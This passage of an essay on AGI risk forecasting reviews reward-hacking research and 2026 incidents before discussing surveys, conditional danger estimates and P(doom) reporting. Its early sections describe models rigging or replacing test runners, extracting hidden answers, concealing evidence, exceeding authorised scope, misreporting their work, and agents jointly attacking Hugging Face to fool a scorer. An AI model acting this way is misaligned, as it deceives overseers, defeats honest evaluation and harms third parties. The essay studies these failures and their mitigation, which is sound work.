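Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, left out the invented documents, used a much more varied set of coding tasks, and let two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, discover the loopholes on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. When it couldn't overwrite the tests in one environment, it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models also cheated more on some tasks unlike the ones they had trained on. But they almost never failed the six tests from Anthropic's experiment, except for one that Kimi sometimes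 failed, as it had before the training.

The two researchers then tried to make the model behave worse by telling it during training, in the strongest terms, that cheating was evil. They hoped it would learn to think of itself as evil when it cheated. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, and the model behaved no worse elsewhere. Both models were capable of turning broadly bad, since they did so when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples instead of using RL.

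Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried the first trick that came to mind and gave up if it failed. In one maze task, they seldom looked for the file that contained the reward function, though they exploited it the few times they found it. A ruthless pursuer of reward would have searched every time. The experiment fits Byrnes's prediction that reward leads to cheating without malice, but it gives little support to his prediction of ruthlessness. It might have been too limited to produce ruthlessness, because nearly all the training involved software and the researchers say they may not have trained hard or long enough.

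OpenAI had already reported something similar. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested a version of o3-mini that cheated on rewards and a GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating at code. Both scored 0% on the main test of wider misalignment, but in GPT-4o a pattern of activity that the researchers link to a "toxic persona" had become stronger. According to a comment under Yudelson and Ivanov's post, several groups had tried to make models misaligned by teaching them to cheat through RL, failed, and published nothing. If that is true, the published experiments make the effect look more common than it is.

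One explanation for the disagreement is that the invented documents train a model to treat cheating as a single trait, and perhaps to associate it with a malicious character. Another commenter suggested that newer models have been trained on many accounts of coding agents that cheat without being evil, and adopt that role instead. On either account, the text a model was trained on affects what it learns from reward. That fits Dung and Mai's view that this kind of spread is peculiar to language models. It would also mean that today's models are still quite different from the agents in older arguments, whose goals come entirely from reward.

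Fooling a test also requires some idea of how the test works. According to *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models in one coding environment began to cheat visibly only once they could also predict, when asked directly, what the evaluator would accept. Training on instructions and human feedback seemed to strengthen this ability, while safety training partly kept models from using it to cheat. A model that behaves well may therefore already have much of the ability needed to fool its evaluators.

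### Cheating by the leading models of 2026

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests new AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400, when it left out the attempts that involved cheating.

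METR trusts none of these numbers. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, so cheating also makes it harder to predict when AGI will arrive, at least for forecasters who extrapolate from time horizons.

METR found the misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had noticed it and reported incidents of its own. A company that catches crude cheating would probably catch systematic attempts to gain power too. METR gives some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which would have encouraged the model to hide its intentions. It would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication,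 but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.)

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their instructions.

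Much of this matches the older arguments. To reach a target score, the agents sought access they weren't supposed to have, deceived their evaluator and treated the rules as obstacles. Other details fit less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others, which an agent that cared only about its own reward would not do. The investigators attribute this partly to a general inclination to help their peers. That seems closer to human solidarity than to MuZero's behavior, though it didn't protect Hugging Face. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that thought about altering their records wanted to deceive the scorer, not people. The incident shows that language models can coordinate to pursue a forbidden subgoal for days, but not that they had aims that would outlast the test.

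Nor does it show that RL was the cause. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour. OpenAI evidently considered such runs risky in themselves, since an agent acts while it learns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack, held back certain larger RL runs for longer, and restarted the big run on August 28 under stricter security.

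Behaviour has not steadily worsened in the models that followed. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September, its most aligned model so far. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the company's tests it kept within its authorised limits more often than Sol, although its reasoning was harder to monitor. In AISI's simulated security tests, however, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may sometimes have detected the simulation. Both results could be correct, since a model can behave better on office tasks and worse when asked to break into systems. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blogger's review of the safety documents, criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for drawing general conclusions about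 alignment from tests of everyday use.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved on "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a job is finished. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still respect its limits.

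This looks a lot like Byrnes's exchange rate, with the model gaining persistence and losing restraint. But OpenAI had not yet found the cause, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* it planned to keep the same underlying model and use RL to reward the right behaviour. The cancellation also shows that the company could detect the problem and was willing to give up a product over it, though an AGI that understood the tests better might be harder to catch.

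### Whether developers can train the problem away

If developers can reward restraint as well as success, more RL need not mean worse behaviour. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's weights change during training on mathematics. The direction of the changes shifted much more when a model was learning to cheat than it did in honest training, so the researchers allowed only changes in directions seen in honest runs. This delayed the cheating and kept the model better at the task, so Byrnes's exchange rate can probably improve. But a delay may not be enough for an AGI that trains for far longer, and the method needs an honest run for comparison.

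Another approach is to accept some cheating and try to keep it from leading to wider misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it helped to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, so that it wouldn't take its own cheating as a sign of bad character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes trying to get the same effect by first training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with being well aligned. One was a mock essay about a 2016 boat-racing program that drove in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment when the model later learned to cheat.

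The most encouraging result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. AI agents devised training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that 28 experienced researchers devised for the same purpose, with up to eight hours each, did less well. Starting the agents off with human ideas made no difference.

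The contest slightly favored the agents, because they could improve their methods against the benchmarks, while the people had to propose theirs in one go. Still, if AI can repair known faults this cheaply, developers may be able to keep up with the damage that reward training does, and a language-model AGI could be much safer than Byrnes expects. But developers would need to be able to measure the faults, and a scheming model might hide them.

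*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how automated alignment research could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it. The research includes many vague questions whose answers are hard to check. If AI researchers make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, people may become confident that a system is safe when it isn't. The study's ten measurable failures are a poor test of this risk, because its designers chose problems where anyone could see whether a method had worked.

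METR's worry about hidden misbehaviour also becomes more serious if models stop reasoning in words. In the discussion under Byrnes's 2026 post, one reader argued that heavier use of RL might cause this. Transformers suit text prediction because they can learn from every word of a passage at once, but they have to write out long reasoning because they have little other way to carry their thoughts forward. In RL, the model has to produce its answers one word at a time anyway, so as RL accounts for more of the training cost, developers have less reason to avoid designs that keep their reasoning in an internal memory. Another reader expected strong incentives for such designs by 2030 to 2032. Byrnes had no opinion on whether the change would come. If it does, a language model that reaches AGI in 2034 will be harder to check for bad aims than one that does so in 2028, even if both have had the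 same amount of RL.

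## What published forecasts assume, and what a missed forecast should change

To apply the mixture formula to a real forecast, a reader needs to know when the forecaster expects AGI, which kind of AI she expects to get there first for each possible arrival date, and how dangerous she thinks each kind would be. The best-known forecasts don't include all of this. Most of the people who run them ask about the date and the danger in separate questions, and they hardly ever ask about the kind of AI.

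### Dates and dangers from separate questions

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it asked them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

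The question has no deadline and isn't conditional on anyone building AGI. Each answer already includes the chance of AGI, so multiplying the answer by that chance would count it twice. To estimate the danger if AGI is built, a reader would have to divide by that chance instead. For a researcher who answers 5% and thinks only AGI could cause such a disaster, an 80% chance of AGI implies a danger of about 6%, and a 20% chance implies a danger of 25%.

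AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The headline figures don't show whether the people who expect this soon are also the worried ones.

Asking a chatbot for a second opinion won't help much. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models were probably repeating a blend of what people had already published.

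The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, a question described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person to run.

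The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 figure without the assumption. With it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%. (Even this is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.)

A month later, the panel answered questions about danger, which the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A takeover that killed nobody wouldn't count, although AI Impacts would count it. Panellists were asked to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 was either slow or rapid, rather than that AGI arrived in a particular year. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in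 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid row is close to a danger estimate for AGI that arrives by 2030. The slow row is harder to interpret because it mixes futures where AGI arrives late with futures where it doesn't arrive this century. Suppose only AGI could cause a catastrophe on this scale. If AGI arrives before 2100 in three quarters of the slow futures, the danger in those futures is 2% divided by 0.75, or 2.7%. The danger would match the rapid scenario's 10% only if AGI arrived in one in five slow futures, which is unlikely given the panel's 80%.

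The panel therefore probably thinks late AGI is less dangerous than early AGI. Part of the difference comes from the forecast's 2100 deadline, since an AGI built in 2085 has only fifteen years to cause a catastrophe before then. The rest seems to come from having more time to prepare. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

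When the institute launched the panel in 2025, it mistakenly reported that experts gave very rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. It corrected the report after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, pointed out that panellists had been predicting how the panel would later judge the matter, not how likely rapid progress was. Multiplying the 10% by this 23%, which gives 2.3%, therefore does not produce a valid joint estimate of rapid progress and the danger.

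The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts dates in more detail. Its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines slightly. The original version of its model estimates when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A company might build one years before AGI, so a reader can't combine this date with someone else's estimate of AGI's danger.

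The forecasting model extrapolates from METR's time horizons for language models, so its early dates assume that the first AGI will be a language model. If language models stalled, the trend would be little help in predicting when another kind of AI might arrive. The forecasting model doesn't attach a danger to any date.

### Danger by date of arrival

The clearest attempt to ask how dangerous AGI would be at different arrival dates came from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*. He knew of many surveys about the date or the danger, but none that had asked how the danger depends on the date. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), posted in September 2022, he asked readers to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods, and gave his own estimates.

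| AGI arrives | Lifland's chance of this | His danger estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

He multiplied each pair of figures and added up the results, which gave 50.45%, in line with his original guess of about 50%. His reasons for the decline all concern preparation, and he didn't mention the kind of AI. He thought more time would help most if alignment needed a lot of technical work, and would hardly matter if alignment turned out to be easy. He was less sure that time would help governments and companies cooperate, because the leading developers might by then care less about safety.

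Most people who answered his questions also gave lower figures for later dates, although they disagreed widely about the level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, went from 95% for AGI before 2025 to 50% for AGI after 2060. Ryan Greenblatt went from 73% to 28%. But two people thought late AGI would be more dangerous, and one of them went from 28% before 2025 to 63% after 2060. Neither explained why. They may have expected a worse kind of AI to replace language models, or governments to become less cooperative.

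Kokotajlo then had the question put on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn a score for accuracy. *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) gives the risk as 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059, and 15% for the rest of the century. These appear to be the forecasters' combined answers. They support the view that later is safer, but forecasters have little reason to get them right. AGI can first arrive in only one of the periods, so most of the answers will never be tested, and a forecaster who correctly predicts the end of humanity won't be alive to receive a score.

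Dates for these dangers have to come from a different Metaculus question, *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), on which 156 forecasters gave a median of February 2039 and a 25% chance by February 2030. Multiplying that 25% by the 50% above would combine answers from different groups of people about different events.

Metaculus also has a "weak AGI" question, which is even less suitable. It requires a system to pass a version of the Turing test and a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, score well on school-level mathematics, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. A commenter under *AI risk timelines 10% chance by year X should be the headline* rightly objected that passing these tests wouldn't make a system dangerous. Forecasters therefore can't pair a date for weak AGI with an estimate of the danger from an AI that could take over the world.

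### The question nobody asks

None of these surveys has separate questions about how dangerous AGI would be if it came from a language model and if it came from something else. On Metaculus, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* covers the kind of AI but not the danger. The median of 267 forecasters was 95% and the mean was about 85%. But deep learning includes MuZero and LeCun's planner as well as language models, so someone could answer 95% and still expect language models to fail to reach AGI.

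A 2020 list of questions on the forum LessWrong came closer. It included a question about whether AGI would come from deep learning with small variations, after one to three more insights as important as deep learning, or after more than three. Another question was whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. The list also covered whether the answer to that question would depend on how suddenly the economy sped up, but not whether it would depend on how many new insights were needed.

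People's beliefs about the kind of AI that will reach AGI affect their forecasts, even when nobody asks about them. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Some who gave low estimates wrote that AI would need a new architecture first. Presumably the same belief affects their dates for AGI, but readers cannot see how it affects their danger estimates.

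### Whether pessimistic answers belong together

Without such details, readers may try to infer the link from how people's opinions correlate. If people who expect AGI soon also tend to expect disaster, it can seem that early AGI must be more dangerous. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts gave a reason to be cautious about this inference in *Against a General Factor of Doom* (November 2022).

Heninger began with a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little faith in current efforts to prevent it were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) than their more optimistic colleagues. He would have expected the most worried experts to be the most willing to consider other methods. He guessed that the experts had first formed a general sense of how bad things were and then answered every question to match it. He suspected that AI safety researchers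 do the same when they estimate how soon AGI will come, how fast it will improve, how hard it is to give an AI good values, and how badly governments will respond.

Heninger admitted that he had no good evidence of this in AI. He checked three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' survey and saw no obvious correlation, but the respondents were machine-learning researchers, few of whom specialise in safety. His climate example is also open to doubt. One commenter said that geoengineering competes with cutting emissions, so people who have spent their careers arguing for cuts may oppose it. Another noted that the climate survey measured whether experts opposed geoengineering, not whether they thought it would work.

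His best example comes from the pandemic. Scientists designed a good vaccine in only two days, but public health agencies let politics influence them far more than he had expected. He had been too pessimistic about the science and too optimistic about the institutions, so no single level of pessimism would have been right about both.

Kokotajlo replied that some of these opinions ought to go together, because if AGI arrives soon and improves quickly, people have less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes, so the danger is greater. He was surprised that people's answers weren't more closely correlated. Another commenter agreed, but listed beliefs that seem to accompany this kind of pessimism without following from it, such as the belief that no warning, however serious, would change anyone's behaviour.

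The two positions are compatible. Kokotajlo gives a reason why one person's danger estimate should depend on the date. Heninger worries about a pattern across many people, which could exist even if nobody believed that the date affected the danger. One forecaster might expect AGI in 2030 and put the danger at 80%, while another expects it in 2060 and puts the danger at 10%. Even if each would give the same estimate for any date, a graph of their opinions would suggest that early AGI is more dangerous.

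How worrying an early date is depends partly on which kind of AI reaches AGI first, which a general sense of doom ignores. Someone who thinks language models are fairly safe and their successor would be worse should worry less about an early date than a late one, because an early AGI is more likely to be a language model. It would be inconsistent for her to hold the usual combination of short timelines and high danger, unless she thought the lack of preparation mattered more.

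### Opposite conclusions from the same news

In 2023 a LessWrong user asked why the success of language models had made so many people more pessimistic. He kept hearing that AGI was now closer and the danger therefore greater. But language models were very different from the AI people had been worried about. They tended to repeat ordinary human wisdom, and he thought it would be much harder for one to improve itself suddenly into a superintelligence. Even as agents, they did their thinking in text that anyone could read. He asked whether humanity could have stumbled on a safer kind of AI. He also offered to bet any amount of money that GPT-5 would not kill everyone, though he could never have had to pay, because no one would be alive to collect if he lost.

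One person who answered had drawn the opposite conclusion. He had expected that it would take elaborate engineering to make an AI pursue goals, but hobbyists had turned GPT-4 into an agent almost at once. One of them had built ChaosGPT, which ran the model in a loop with instructions to destroy humanity. To him this was overwhelming evidence that an AI can combine intelligence with any goal. He had also thought that only huge central computers would be able to run advanced AI, and now expected it to be cheap and available to everyone. (ChaosGPT shows that a user can give a language model a terrible goal. It is much weaker evidence that a model would develop one by itself.)

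Another commenter agreed that an AI that learns to predict the world before it learns to act is safer than one trained on harder and harder games until it can play "Real Life", but he still didn't think things would probably be fine.

These people disagreed about different parts of the mixture formula. The news about language models brought the expected date forward, which leaves less time to prepare. It made language models more likely to be the first AGI, which lowers the danger if they are the safer kind. It also changed people's opinions of how dangerous a language model would be, and they could reasonably disagree about whether to raise or lower that estimate. A single figure for P(doom) combines these effects, so two people whose figures both stayed at 30% might have changed their minds about all three.

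### What a missed date changes

Suppose nobody has built AGI by the end of 2035. In the earlier invented example, the danger estimate for AGI then rises from 22% to 35%. If the dangers of the two paradigms are swapped, it falls from 28% to 15%. People who agreed on every date but disagreed about which paradigm is more dangerous would therefore draw opposite conclusions about AGI's danger.

The danger given AGI and the chance of a catastrophe by a particular year, such as 2045, can move in opposite directions, because the second also depends on how likely AGI is to arrive by then. Suppose that a third of the late arrivals come by 2045, whichever kind of AI reaches AGI first, and that any catastrophe happens as soon as AGI arrives. The table adds a third case, in which both kinds are equally dangerous.

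| Danger for language models and the new paradigm | Danger given AGI, before and after the miss | Chance of catastrophe by 2045, before and after the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 22% → 35% | 13.6% → 11.7% |
| 40% and 10% | 28% → 15% | 24.4% → 5.0% |
| 22% and 22% | 22% → 22% | 16.7% → 7.3% |

In the top row, AGI now looks more dangerous, but a catastrophe by 2045 is slightly less likely because only ten years are left for one to happen. Someone who says in 2036 that her P(doom) has gone down might mean the last column. She might be right and still have reason to think safety work is more urgent than before.

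A missed forecast doesn't always change the estimate of danger much. Lifland thought the danger declined only gradually with later arrival, so by his 2022 figures, reaching 2040 without AGI would lower his estimate from about 50% to 47%.

How much a missed date should change also depends on what the forecaster predicted. When *AI 2027* came out in 2025, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute either forecast. Kokotajlo later put about 28% on transformative AI arriving in the presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on everything later. If it hasn't arrived by January 2033, that will count mildly against his forecast, since he considered arrival by then 63% likely. He should then rescale his remaining probabilities to about 35% for the following term and 65% for later dates.

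### Which arguments a miss should weaken

A missed date mostly changes how much each argument about danger matters, not whether it is true. If reward training makes language models cheat, it will still do so in 2036. But in the invented example, the new paradigm's share of the remaining futures rises from 40% to 83%, so Byrnes's argument about reward functions applies to about twice the share. The miss would also give his view some support, since he predicted, with reasons, that language models wouldn't reach AGI. MIRI's argument from competence applies to any AI that is good at long projects, so the miss would neither strengthen nor weaken it.

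A missed forecast weakens an argument about danger when the miss is evidence against a premise they share. Suppose someone expects AGI by 2032 because she thinks that an AI able to do AI research will improve itself within months. She also expects a catastrophe, because nobody would have time to react. If AI has been doing most AI research since 2029 and progress has hardly sped up by 2033, the premise was probably wrong, and she should be less confident in both her timeline and the catastrophe. If AI still can't do the research, the premise is untested, and her argument for danger is as strong as it was before, even though her date was wrong.

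After a missed forecast, people often simply trust the forecaster less. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. The first gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 and puts the danger at 80%. The second gives a 20% chance and puts the danger at 10%. The reader averages their danger estimates and gets 45%. If 2035 passes without AGI, the second forecaster deserves four times as much trust about dates as the first. If the reader also trusts the second forecaster four times as much about danger, the reader's estimate falls to 24%. But if the reader thinks the forecasters' opinions about danger have nothing to do with their opinions about dates, the estimate should stay at 45%.

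The lower figure is correct only if being right about dates is a sign of being right about danger. It may be, if both opinions come from the same detailed understanding of AI. This is less clear if Heninger is right that both come from a general mood. The first forecaster's missed forecast might then be a sign that he is too gloomy about everything, but it isn't evidence about the particular arguments he gave.

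### Why the cause of the delay matters

The three causes of delay discussed earlier lead to different danger estimates. If the danger is 10% for language models and 40% for the new paradigm, the estimate before any delay is 16%. It rises to 32.5% if language models stall, stays at 16% if a war slows everything down equally, and rises to 25% if governments ban only the largest training runs. If the two dangers are swapped, the estimate before any delay is 34%, and the three delays change it to 17.5%, 34% and 25%, in the same order.

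These figures leave out how much preparation would happen during a ten-year delay, which could be a lot or almost none depending on the cause. A ban would probably come from governments that had begun to take the danger seriously, and they might use the time well, which would make every kind of AI safer. A war would also give researchers extra years but might leave them with little money and no foreign colleagues.

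A forecaster in 2036 will also know much more than that AGI hasn't arrived. If language models can do almost every office job by then and are still improving, they will have missed the date only narrowly, and it would be a mistake to conclude that a new paradigm will probably replace them. If they have hardly improved since 2029, a forecaster who followed their progress should have changed her mind years before 2035, so the missed date matters most to someone who hadn't followed it.

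One way to avoid rationalising afterwards is to decide beforehand what would count as evidence. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers collected 75 questions and had participants estimate how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The question of whether language models are still the leading kind of AI in 2032 would suit this method well. A forecaster could state now what her danger estimate would be if the answer were yes and if it were no.

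### How to report an estimate

A forecaster can show all of this by giving the date first, then the kind of AI for each date, then the danger for each kind, and finally the total. The invented example would look like this.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | AGI by 2035: 64%. Later: 36%. Never: 0% |
| Kind of AI at each date | Language model: 84% if by 2035, 17% if later. Otherwise a new paradigm |
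| Danger for each kind | Language model: 10%. New paradigm: 40%. The same at either date |
| Total | 22%, of which 9.4 points come from AGI by 2035 and 12.6 from later AGI |

The forecaster should define AGI and catastrophe so that readers can compare her figures with other people's. Few real forecasters would put the chance that nobody ever builds AGI at zero. If she puts it at 20%, her chances of AGI arriving in each of the two periods must add up to 80%, and her total becomes the overall chance of a catastrophe from AGI rather than the chance of one if AGI is built. If she thinks preparation will make a difference, she needs a separate danger figure for each kind of AI in each period, which makes four figures instead of two. She can add a line for a hybrid if she thinks one is likely enough.

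The total should come from the other figures, but most people already have a total in mind, and the two may disagree. One person who answered the 2020 questions on LessWrong found that his other answers implied 47.6% for the last question, while his intuitive estimate was about 41%. He planned to enter the calculated figure. Another user objected that the question came last only because of how the list was ordered, and advised him to adjust all his answers until they were consistent and each still seemed reasonable. A forecaster whose parts add up to 22% but whose instinctive estimate is 50% should do the same. She may find that she has underestimated the danger of language models, or that her 50% reflected only a mood.

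Someone who thinks every kind of AI is equally dangerous can use the same format and write the same danger estimate on each line. Her readers will then know that a missed date shouldn't change that estimate, which they couldn't have learned from the total alone.
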